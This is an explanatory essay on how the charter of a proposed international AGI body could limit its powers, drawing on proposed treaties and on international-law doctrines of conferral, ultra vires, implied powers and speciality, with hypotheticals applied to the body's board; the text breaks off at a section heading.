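# Charter limits on a joint AGI body: restricted purposes, ultra vires review and sunset clauses

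## What a joint AGI body would be and what its charter could limit

A joint AGI body is a proposed kind of international organization through which several states would develop and control artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. The states would found the body by treaty, and that treaty, its charter, could give it a narrow mandate, list forbidden uses, and set a date on which its powers expire. Founders of international organizations have written such limits for generations, with mixed results. The limits would be harder to uphold in a joint AGI body than in most organizations, because the body, or the members that dominate it, would hold the most capable AI in existence while everyone else tried to enforce the charter.

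No joint AGI body exists. Researchers have proposed several, and the proposals differ on who would belong, what would happen to AI development elsewhere, and whether the body should start work now or only after a long halt.

### The proposals

In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early version of such a body, a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a set size, for which the paper suggested 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that go into training a model). The facility's core mandate would be to build as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible, and if its researchers could not prove a system safe, they would have to stop and wait for new evidence. The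 paper did not address political feasibility. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) later called on governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without waiting for another warning shot.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prohibition first and possibly a joint project later. In its draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors those above 10²² and restricts research that leads toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution, alongside a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend.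 The order matters for a charter because a body founded at that point would start with inspectors already watching the world's AI chips, whereas MAGIC would have had to set up its monitoring and its laboratory at the same time.

The most concrete text is a draft treaty in plain English, appended to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill published by the research organization Forethought. MacAskill calls the proposed organization "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that built the first global communications satellite network. The core idea is to give countries other than the United States real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the US government. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the surrounding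 work as research the organization does not plan to continue.

The project's stated aim is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity and to prevent destructive or destabilizing uses of it. The proposal defines AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that can perform essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human workers, whatever their level of expertise. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Large companies could also join, but without votes.

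Members would also accept a restriction on AI development outside the project, but the note's summary and draft treaty differ on what it is. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the draft treaty, they may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the organization approves and can check that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The draft treaty therefore gives the organization a licensing power. The organization may also move the threshold as the technology changes, so it would decide how much of the world's AI development needs its permission.

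Most decisions would take a simple majority of votes, weighted by each member's investment. The draft treaty reserves a two-thirds majority for "major decisions":

- which company gets the contract to develop AGI
- constraints on the written principles that the AI must follow, for instance that it must not be loyal to any single country or person
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
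- when to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run)
- whether to exclude a willing applicant from membership
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the organization's agreements

The main text of the note also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. Changes to the training threshold are not on the list.

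### What governments have done so far

Official steps up to early December 2026 point toward oversight and ordinary research cooperation. The closest to a shared laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, and participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years. Its founders want a non-profit laboratory that practises open science, which is very different from an organization that keeps a dangerous model under guard. People often call any such venture a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization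 for AI* (2025) found no consistent opinion on what a CERN for AI would be or do, and distinguished five concepts.

On 21 September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called on UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) did not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that in November the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Two days later,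 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to the text, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed to their own dialogue on superintelligence, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the American account, in which the two countries would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. None of that involves building anything together. MacAskill's plan cannot begin without the United States, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree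 on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Conferral and acts beyond a body's powers

A state may generally do whatever international law does not forbid. An international organization may do only what its members have empowered it to do, a principle that lawyers call conferral. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, describes how it works. States normally write the powers into the founding treaty, and each state's grant takes effect only when that state ratifies. The treaty distributes the powers among the organization's organs, which are its decision-making parts, such as an assembly, a council or a board. (MacAskill's main organ would be a board of governors, with a representative of every country that holds more than 1% of the investment.)

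Some lawyers argue that an organ's powers come from the treaty, not the member states. Sarooshi finds this too formal and points to Article 24 of the UN Charter, under which the members "confer" on the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security. The dispute matters in practice because if the powers come from the members, the members may have to answer for how the organization uses them.

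An organization can also receive powers from an agreement other than its charter. Sarooshi gives the example of the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War, which left Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States to decide the future of Italy's African colonies. If they could not agree within a year, the UN General Assembly would decide. They failed to agree, and the Assembly took on the decision. Some members of a joint AGI body could likewise use a side agreement to offer it a new task, such as a military one. Whether it could accept would depend on its charter, and Sarooshi observes that organizations have increasingly read their own powers broadly.

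An act that the charter does not authorize is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". The doctrine took its classic form in English company law. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875), the company's registered objects were to make and sell railway carriages and other railway equipment and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to build the line. When the company backed out, Riche sued. The House of Lords held that the contract was void because it lay outside the objects, and that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid. Founders responded by registering objects broad enough to cover almost any business. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the Lords reluctantly accepted a clause that allowed a rubber company to underwrite shares in an oil company. In *Bell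 Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that allowed any business the directors thought they could usefully combine with the company's main one. Parliament later abolished most of the doctrine. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unlimited unless its articles restrict them, and nobody can challenge the validity of its acts on the ground that its constitution did not allow them.

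### Four kinds of limit

The limit in Riche's case was a restricted purpose, meaning that the founding document states what the body is for and anything else is beyond its powers. Such a clause constrains a body only if its wording is precise, and much of MacAskill's is vague. His treaty would create an organization to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI", and "beneficial" includes AI that is broadly good for society and helps people live longer and happier lives. A board could defend almost any deployment as beneficial, much as the directors of Bell Houses could defend almost any sideline. His definition of "secure" is stricter. It requires that nobody can steal the models even with a state-level cyberattack, and outside experts could at least try to test that.

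A banned use is something the body may not do even in pursuit of its purpose. The draft includes a commitment not to use AI to violate the national sovereignty of members or of non-members in good standing. Which non-members are in good standing is one of the major decisions that members would vote on, so they would be deciding which outsiders the ban protects.

A charter can also limit how long the body or its powers last. An expiry date ends the body, or one of its powers, on a set day or after a set event. MacAskill's draft, for example, calls its whole arrangement interim and sets a deadline for a definitive one. A renewal vote requires members to decide at intervals whether the body should continue. How strong a limit this is depends largely on whether the mandate ends or continues by default if they cannot agree.

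### What unanimous members can undo

None of these limits binds all the members acting together. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets general rules for how states make and end treaties. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 54 lets them end it at any time if all of them consent. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A clause that declared the charter unamendable would not help, because the same parties could agree to delete it. States have more freedom here than the shareholders in Riche's case, whom Parliament, through the Companies Act 1862, did not allow to rewrite their company's objects. No legislature has the authority to impose a similar rule on the parties to a treaty.

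Article 37 of the Convention contains a partial exception for outsiders. If a treaty gives a right to a state that is not a party, and the parties originally meant that right to be irrevocable, they may not revoke it without that state's consent. A charter's drafters could use this rule to prevent members from revoking the promise on sovereignty by themselves, at least in law.

A charter can therefore bind the organization, its staff and a majority of its members, but not a unanimous membership. The protection this gives depends on how many states must agree to an amendment. Nine founders can reach unanimity more easily than 190, and a charter may require less than unanimity. MacAskill's, for example, allows amendment by two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, a coalition large enough to approve a risky deployment could also remove the clause that forbids it.

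### Three questions about any limit

Against anyone short of that coalition, the value of a limit depends on who can find a breach, what consequence follows, and whether that consequence requires the body's cooperation. In Riche's case, a court found the breach and held the contract void. The court didn't need the company's cooperation because it only had to refuse to make the company pay.

Suppose a bare majority in Intelsat for AGI deployed a model without the two-thirds vote that the draft requires. The draft names no court to rule on the breach. Enforcement is also a major decision requiring two-thirds, so the members who broke the rule could block any response. Even if the outvoted members got a ruling that the decision was void, that would not by itself stop the model from running in the organization's data centres. MacAskill evidently sees this problem, because his note adds kill switches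 and divides the model weights among the founding members.

An expiry date makes a breach much easier to detect, since anyone can tell when the date has passed. But enforcing it still depends on cooperation from the staff, who could stay at their desks and keep the computers running. Members who respond to a breach by withholding money or chips are in a stronger position, because they can do so without the body's cooperation.

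## How courts read extra powers into a charter

Conferral limits an organization to the powers that its members gave it, but no treaty lists every power an organization will need. Courts fill the gaps with implied powers, which they infer from the organization's purposes or its listed powers. The idea comes from American constitutional law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could create a national bank, although the Constitution mentions no such power. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that if the end was legitimate, Congress could choose any appropriate means that the Constitution did not prohibit.

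Gadkowski (2016), in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*, cautions that the doctrine could not be carried over unchanged from federal states to international organizations. The international version took shape mainly in three advisory opinions from the UN's principal court. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and is not binding in itself. The General Assembly requested all three, and each time a majority of the judges found that the UN had the disputed power.

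### The claim for a murdered mediator

In September 1948, members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, shot dead the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The UN Charter does not address whether the UN can claim compensation when a state is responsible for an injury to one of its agents. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim for the damage to itself, such as the cost of replacing the agent, and whether it could also claim for the damage to the victim or his heirs.

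In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own damage and, by eleven votes to four, that it could claim for the victim's. The judges first had to establish that the UN was a legal person with rights it could assert against states. They inferred this from its tasks and organs under the Charter and from the members' duty to assist it. They added that the UN could not do its work if 58 foreign ministries had to act together whenever it had a claim.

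A claim for the victim's damage was harder to justify, because by tradition a state claimed only for its own nationals. The judges held that the UN also has unwritten powers, if these are conferred on it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The UN must send people on dangerous missions, and they need protection to do their work. If they had to rely on their own governments for it, they might lose their independence, and some have no government to rely on. The judges concluded that the UN must be able to claim on their behalf. The power was modest, because the judges assumed that the state had already broken an obligation to the UN, which could then protest, negotiate and, if the state consented, go to a tribunal.

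The judges also allowed claims against states outside the UN, which mattered because Israel did not join until a month after the opinion. In their view, fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create an organization whose legal personality even non-members had to recognize.

### Hackworth's narrower test

The American judge, Hackworth, disagreed that the UN could claim for the harm done to the victim. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, he called the UN an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers" and presumed that its members had written down whatever powers they meant to give it. He accepted an implied power only if it was necessary to exercise an express one.

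The claim for the UN's own damage passed this test. The Charter gives the UN the legal capacity its functions require, and a 1946 convention allows it to make contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings. Hackworth thought it obvious that an organization with those powers must be able to press its own claims against governments. The claim for the victim failed the test because the victim's own state could still bring it. If the members wanted the UN to claim for their nationals, they could agree to that separately.

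In Bernadotte's case the two approaches might have produced much the same sum of money, since Hackworth would have let the UN recover any reasonable compensation that it had paid to the family under a contract or an established policy. But the majority went further from the text, reaching the new power from a duty through several inferences, each plausible, while Hackworth would allow only one inference from a listed power. Hackworth pointed out that the charters of the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and many others contain the same clause on staff independence, so the majority's argument would give all of them the new power too. The weakness of his own test is that a stateless agent, or one whose government preferred not to offend the other side, would have had to rely on whatever the UN chose to pay.

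*World Court and United Nations Charter*, a 1962 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, defended the broader approach. It argued that most UN members had by then played no part in drafting the Charter, so the drafters' intentions were becoming a fiction, and that a strict reading was as likely to defeat the UN's purposes as to serve them. That argument would carry less weight in a new body with nine founders, because their negotiators could still explain what they meant.

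### A tribunal that binds its creator

In 1949 the General Assembly set up an Administrative Tribunal to hear employment complaints from UN staff. Its judgments were final and without appeal. When the tribunal awarded compensation in eleven cases, the Secretary-General asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay it. Several governments objected, and the Assembly asked whether it could refuse.

In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly could not refuse to honor the tribunal's awards to UN staff. The UN Charter does not expressly authorize the creation of courts. But the UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, and disputes with staff were inevitable. The judges thought that leaving employees without a remedy would hardly be consistent with the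 Charter's aim of promoting freedom and justice. They concluded that the power to create a tribunal was essential to an efficient Secretariat.

The objecting governments replied that even if the Assembly needed a tribunal, it did not need one whose judgments bound the Assembly itself. The judges agreed that a weaker tribunal had been possible, but held that the "precise nature and scope" of the measure was for the Assembly alone to decide. This loosened the 1949 test considerably. An organization must still show that it needs a power of some kind, but it may then choose a stronger version than it needs.

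Another objection was that the Assembly could not use an implied power to restrict its express power over the budget. The judges answered that approving a budget includes paying debts the organization already owes. They also saw nothing odd in a body creating a court that could bind it, because national legislatures do so regularly. The Assembly remained free to abolish the tribunal or provide for review of its future decisions.

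Hackworth dissented again. As Gadkowski recounts, he argued that the Charter already dealt with the subject expressly in Article 22, which lets the Assembly create subsidiary organs to perform its own functions. He argued that judging disputes was not one of those functions, and that the Assembly could not use an implied power to create a different kind of organ from the one Article 22 allowed. Gadkowski finds great merit in this, partly because of the old maxim that nobody can transfer more rights than he has. The majority answered that the Assembly was using its power to regulate staff relations, not handing over a function of its own.

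The 1954 reasoning could support charter limits on a joint AGI body. MacAskill's board of governors, for example, could argue that it needs a court to settle disputes over the treaty, and could make that court's rulings final and binding on the board. This protection would last only as long as the board wanted, since a board that can create a court by resolution can normally abolish it the same way.

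### Peacekeepers in Suez and the Congo

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. In 1956, after Israel, France and Britain intervened in Egypt, the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed, so the Council could not act and called the General Assembly into emergency session. The Assembly created a force to supervise the ceasefire, and the force entered Egypt with the government's consent. In 1960, the newly independent Congo asked for military help, and the Security Council authorized the Secretary-General to provide it. The Assembly set aside $100 million for the Congo operation for the first ten months of 1961. Some members refused to pay. The Assembly asked whether the costs of the two forces were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter obliges members to share.

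In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice concluded by nine votes to five that the peacekeeping costs in dispute were expenses of the UN. The judges reasoned that an expense counts if it serves one of the UN's purposes, the most important of which is keeping the peace. They also set out a general presumption that a UN action is within the organization's powers if it is "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes".

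In 1949 and 1954 the judges asked whether the UN could do its work properly without the power in question. In 1962 they required only that the action suit one of the UN's purposes, which include peace, friendly relations among nations, and cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. They said these purposes were broad but not unlimited, and gave little indication of where the limits lay.

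The judges relied on the Charter's text as well as the presumption. They found support for the Suez force in articles that let the Assembly recommend measures for the peaceful settlement of disputes, and for the Congo force in the Security Council's power to act through the Secretary-General. They also stressed that neither force was an enforcement action against a state, which only the Security Council could order.

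The Court's Polish president, Bohdan Winiarski, dissented. According to Gadkowski, he objected that the Charter states its purposes too vaguely to test whether an act is legal, and that an organ does not act lawfully merely because it pursues one of them. In Winiarski's view, if the Charter's procedures sometimes kept the UN from doing something useful for peace, that was how its founders had designed it. The Soviet judge, Vladimir Koretsky, objected to a method in which the end justifies the means. Gadkowski attributes much of their resistance to socialist legal doctrine, whose adherents distrusted strong international organizations. The objection has outlasted that doctrine, since Western scholars such as Jan Klabbers and Nigel White also read the opinion as close to a theory of inherent powers, under which an organization may do whatever its purposes call for.

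### The tests compared

| Test | What the action must serve | How close the link must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackworth's test | A power listed in the charter | Necessary for using that power |
| Necessary implication | A duty of the organization | Essential to the duty, although the organ may choose a stronger measure than it needs |
| Stated purpose | A purpose named in the charter | Appropriate for the purpose, after which the objector has to show why the action is invalid |

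Under Hackworth's test, a narrow list of powers limits the organization even if the drafters gave it broad aims. Under necessary implication, the organization's duties matter as much as its listed powers, so it can acquire new powers when its work becomes harder. Under the purposes test, what the organization may do depends most on the treaty's opening articles, which diplomats tend to fill with broad and agreeable language.

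The judges took a narrower view of the doctrine in 1996, when they ruled on a request from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons. They returned to the language of necessary implication and found that the organization had no implied power to address that subject. Gadkowski regards this as their most restrictive opinion on implied powers. He quotes Klabbers, who thought the doctrine had been useful while organizations were still developing but "has passed its heyday" in settled ones. A joint AGI body would still be developing, with a short charter, a fast-changing technology and many situations that its founders had not foreseen.

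### Where implication stops

An organization cannot claim an implied power that its charter expressly forbids. Marshall made the same exception in *McCulloch*, and in 1954 the International Court of Justice noted that the UN Charter had "no indication to the contrary" before inferring the power to create a tribunal. Nishitani's *The Doctrine of Implied Powers* describes how the United States went further in that case, arguing that an implied power must fit with the charter's other provisions and that those provisions must not exclude it. Even Finn Seyersted, the Norwegian jurist best known for defending inherent powers, accepted that an organization may not do what its constitution rules out.

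There is little disagreement about the principle, but how much it protects depends on how judges read the prohibition. The International Court of Justice's opinion on peacekeeping shows how a narrow reading can weaken that protection. Article 11 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to refer any question on which "action" is necessary to the Security Council. Opponents of the Suez force took this to mean that the Assembly could not act alone. The Court read "action" as coercive action only, so the prohibition did not apply to the force.

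Practice can also weaken a charter rule. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for the Security Council's substantive decisions, which suggests that an abstention should block them. The Council has long allowed decisions to pass despite such abstentions, and the judges accepted this in 1971. Scholars distinguish such customary powers from implied ones because customary powers come from what members later agree to in practice, not from the charter, so a member's objection can matter. Gadkowski notes that nobody could base the Suez force on custom, since France and the Soviet Union openly denied that the Assembly had the power to create it.

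### A cyber operation against a rival project

The draft treaty that Forethought published aims to benefit all of humanity and prevent destructive uses of AI. Under the 1962 test, a purpose this broad makes it easier to justify extra powers. Suppose a company in a non-member country is training a powerful model, and the board of the joint AGI body wants to break into the company's computers and stop the training. Suppose also that the members have created a tribunal that can hear objections.

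Hackworth would look for a listed power that the operation serves. The body may build AGI and license large training runs by its members, but sabotaging an outsider is not necessary for either. He would probably let the body defend its own network, since it could not otherwise keep its models secure, but that power would not cover an attack on a competitor that had left it alone.

Under necessary implication, much would depend on whether preventing destructive uses is a duty of the body or only a hope. If it is a duty, the board could follow the 1949 reasoning and argue that the rival's model may be destructive, the rival's government will not act, and so the body must. The objectors could fairly reply that sabotage is not essential if diplomacy or a cut-off of chips might work. They could also point out that a power to bring a legal claim against a state that has broken an obligation is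 very different from a power to wreck a company's computers. But if the tribunal accepted that the body has some power to stop outside projects, the board could rely on the 1954 opinion to argue that the choice of method was its own.

The purposes test favours the board most. Stopping a dangerous training run is plainly appropriate for preventing destructive uses, so the tribunal would start by assuming that the operation was valid. The objectors could reply that the peacekeepers had gone in with consent and had not fought any state. That reply would carry less weight here because the judges took the line between consent and coercion largely from the UN Charter, which reserves enforcement to the Security Council, and MacAskill's draft has no similar division. A better argument is that no one can transfer a right they do not have. International law forbids states to intervene coercively in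 each other's affairs, so the members could not give their organization the right to do so.

The draft's promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of non-members in good standing could settle the matter under every test. For that, the rival's country must be in good standing, which the members decide by vote, and breaking into a computer from abroad must violate sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether it does. Britain, one of the proposed founders, has argued that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive intervention. A tribunal that accepted this view could read "sovereignty" narrowly, much as the judges in 1962 read "action".

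### Inspectors in a non-member's data centres

Now suppose the board wants to inspect data centres in non-member countries and order them to shut down dangerous training runs. Hackworth's test gives the same answer as before, because the licensing power covers only members. Under necessary implication, the board has a stronger case than it had for sabotage, at least for inspections, because it cannot prevent dangerous uses it doesn't know about. The purposes test would easily support inspections.

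But a power under the charter does not give the body rights against non-members. Even if the tribunal found that the body may run inspections, a non-member would have no duty to admit the inspectors, because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted it. The 1949 opinion would not help much. The International Court of Justice let the UN bring claims against non-members because its fifty founders represented the vast majority of the world's states, whereas the AGI body has only nine founders. The Court also assumed that the non-member had broken an obligation it already owed. Inspectors could still enter if the host country agreed, much as the peacekeepers entered Egypt, and even Hackworth accepted that states can give an organization extra authority by a separate agreement.

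Drafters who wanted to keep the body out of both activities would need an express ban on interfering with computers outside its control, worded to cover remote intrusion and to apply to every country. Narrowing the body's aim to preventing destructive uses of its own models would not be enough alone, because the board could still say that stopping a dangerous rival benefits humanity.

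## The rule that an organization may act only in its own field

Implied powers let an organization do things its charter does not mention, but the principle of speciality confines it to the field its members assigned to it. In the leading case, decided in July 1996, the International Court of Justice refused to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether using nuclear weapons would break international law.

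### A question from the World Health Assembly

The question came out of a campaign by doctors and lawyers. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War worked through the WHO while a lawyers' association sought a similar request from the UN General Assembly, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026). In 1993, Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico brought the proposal to the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members have a vote. Vanuatu's representative blamed nuclear activity in the Pacific for cancers, miscarriages and birth defects on its islands.

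*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts the debate. Britain, France, Russia and the United States objected that the WHO was the wrong place for the subject. The WHO's legal counsel thought that the Assembly could consider whether using nuclear weapons would violate the WHO constitution, but that it could not ask the Court whether their use was lawful in general, because that question was outside its mandate.

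The delegates voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40, to send both parts together. They asked whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution.

### How the judges reached their refusal

The WHO is a specialized agency, a separate organization that works with the UN under an agreement. The UN Charter allows such agencies to request advisory opinions only on legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO's question was a legal one, regardless of any political motives behind it. The Court then had to decide whether the question arose within the scope of the WHO's activities.

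The judges started with the WHO constitution. Under Article 1, the organization's objective is for all peoples to attain the highest possible level of health. Article 2 lists 22 functions, such as coordinating international health work and proposing treaties on health. None of them mentions the legality of a hazardous activity. The last is a catch-all that allows the WHO "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". The World Health Assembly had relied on the catch-all and three other functions, but they found that none of the four had a sufficient connection with the question.

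The judges reasoned that the health effects of nuclear weapons are separate from the legality of using them. The WHO could study those effects and take measures to protect the population, but the injuries and the WHO's work would be the same whether or not an attack was lawful. The Assembly had argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only remedy, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could pursue only the kinds of prevention that its listed functions covered. They also pointed out that the WHO's own experts, in a 1987 report that the Assembly cited, had declined to outline political steps for preventing nuclear war.

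The judges then considered whether the WHO had an implied power to raise the issue. They relied on the principle of speciality, which they traced to a 1927 opinion on the European Commission of the Danube, a body that regulated shipping on the river. Under that opinion, the Commission had only the functions that its statute gave it for its special purpose, but it could use them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. Applying the necessary implication test, the judges held that the WHO's purposes did not require a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons, and that granting it one would be "tantamount to disregarding the principle of speciality".

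The judges also considered how the UN system divides powers. The UN has general powers and is responsible for the use of force and disarmament, while each agency has powers in one sector. The judges thought the notion of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing if an agency needed only to show that a weapon could affect its objectives. War disrupts farming, schooling and aviation as well as health, so the agencies for food, education and civil aviation could have made the same claim.

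The WHO's supporters answered that the World Health Assembly had adopted the request by the required majority and that the UN General Assembly had later welcomed it. The judges held that following the voting rules cannot make an ultra vires act valid, and they read the General Assembly's welcome as political support only. They found, by eleven votes to three, that they could not give the opinion.

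### The dissents

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought his colleagues had misread the question. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, he took the WHO to be asking whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break its duties under the WHO's constitution. An organization has good reason to ask this, because a member's breach may obstruct its work and the organization may be able to take remedial steps.

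Shahabuddeen also argued that the Court's refusal to answer the question in effect answered it. If the constitution obliged members not to use such weapons, the WHO would have some competence to ask about a breach. By denying that competence, the majority implied that there was no such obligation, and so no breach. The majority responded that the WHO could not ask about its constitution "in relation to matters outside the scope of its functions". This does not fully answer the objection, because what counts as outside the WHO's functions depends partly on what its constitution requires of members.

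Weeramantry objected that the agencies' work overlaps and that they do not necessarily operate in "closed compartments". He warned that this refusal, the Court's first to an authorized UN body or agency, might discourage others from asking. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996), Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone also argued that responsibilities overlap. The UN Charter gives the General Assembly responsibilities for health too, so its drafters evidently expected some overlap. If fields were exclusive, Koroma argued, one could accuse even the Security Council of trespassing when it dealt with humanitarian aid.

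Scholars were also divided. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* reports that some jurists saw the decision as a backward step in the law of international organizations, while others thought it was correct. Some critics called the Court's reading formalistic. The line between effects and legality does look artificial from a public health perspective, because changing the law is an ordinary way to prevent disease. In 2003, for example, the WHO's members adopted a treaty that restricts tobacco advertising. Whether an activity is legal affects how many people engage in it, and so how many fall ill. The argument from the UN system is stronger, because it holds even if legality greatly affects health.

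### The same subject on the same day

The campaign's lawyers had meanwhile persuaded the UN General Assembly, which voted in December 1994 by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), issued the same day it refused the WHO's request. It advised, by the president's casting vote, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

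*Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* suggests that the General Assembly's request may best explain why the Court refused the WHO's, since it let the judges enforce the limits on an agency and still address the subject. They might have been less strict if only the WHO had asked.

### How much the case proves

The case shows that an outside court can hold an organization to its field even after most of the members voting have voted to go beyond it. The WHO's legal counsel had given much the same advice three years earlier, and the delegates ignored him. But the Court stopped only a request for its own opinion, which it could do by declining to answer, so nobody had to force the WHO to give anything up or shut anything down.

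The refusal also came almost three years after the Court received the WHO's letter. The delay did little harm, because the WHO could not obtain the opinion in the meantime. If the board of a joint AGI body deployed a model for a task outside the body's field, the model could stay in use throughout a case that long.

The principle has remained in use, and in 2011 the UN's International Law Commission quoted the Court's account of speciality in its commentary on the responsibility of international organizations. An agency can easily satisfy the scope requirement when it stays close to its own subject. In 2023, the International Labour Organization (ILO) asked the Court whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. A labour convention falls within the ILO's field, unlike the law of war, which the WHO had asked about. According to Orlando Advocate's *Right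 to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, the judges agreed unanimously in May 2026 that they had jurisdiction, and found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right.

### A field that touches every other

Health is a broad field, but most activities clearly fall outside it. AI is harder to confine because it is a tool that people can use for almost any kind of work. If a charter defined a body's field simply as AI, designing vaccines, trading shares and screening asylum claims would all arguably fall within it, as long as the body used its models to do them.

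Labour is perhaps the closest precedent, since every industry employs people. In 1922, France disputed whether the ILO could deal with farm workers. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, advised that it could, but advised on the same day that methods of agricultural production were outside the ILO's field. Four years later, it went slightly further, advising that the ILO could propose rules on night work, such as those for bakeries, that also covered employers who did the work themselves, if this was necessary to protect employees.

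The nearest equivalent for a joint AGI body would be a line between making AI and using it. The body would train, test and guard the models, while members and companies decided what to do with them. Running an investment fund would then be outside its field, even if its models were very good at picking shares. MacAskill's draft treaty does not draw this line, because it lets the organization decide when to deploy a model.

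Even with a clear text, it would be hard to tell which of the laboratory's activities fell within the body's field. The body would use its own models to write code, run experiments and defend its network, and could hardly build advanced AI otherwise. Its board might then argue that the investment fund was also part of development, because the profits would pay for the next training run. Objectors could cite the 1996 opinion, in which the judges refused to treat everything that affects an organization's objectives as part of its field. But that case differs because the WHO could do its job without knowing whether nuclear weapons were legal, whereas a laboratory cannot keep working without money.

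Speciality would be a more effective limit if the board tried to rule on outside events that affect AI. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off the supply of advanced chips. The body would have to find other suppliers whichever side was in the right, so by the reasoning of the 1996 opinion it would have no authority to rule on whether the war was legal. This limit is worth having, but the founders would probably worry more about what the board did with its models.

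The argument from the UN system would also be weaker. The judges in 1996 could point to UN organs that already dealt with disarmament. A body that nine states had founded outside that system would have no related organs, so a tribunal could not infer the limits of its field from theirs. The charter could set some limits by expressly reserving subjects such as defence, policing and taxation to the member governments.

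### Permitted activities or a statement of purpose

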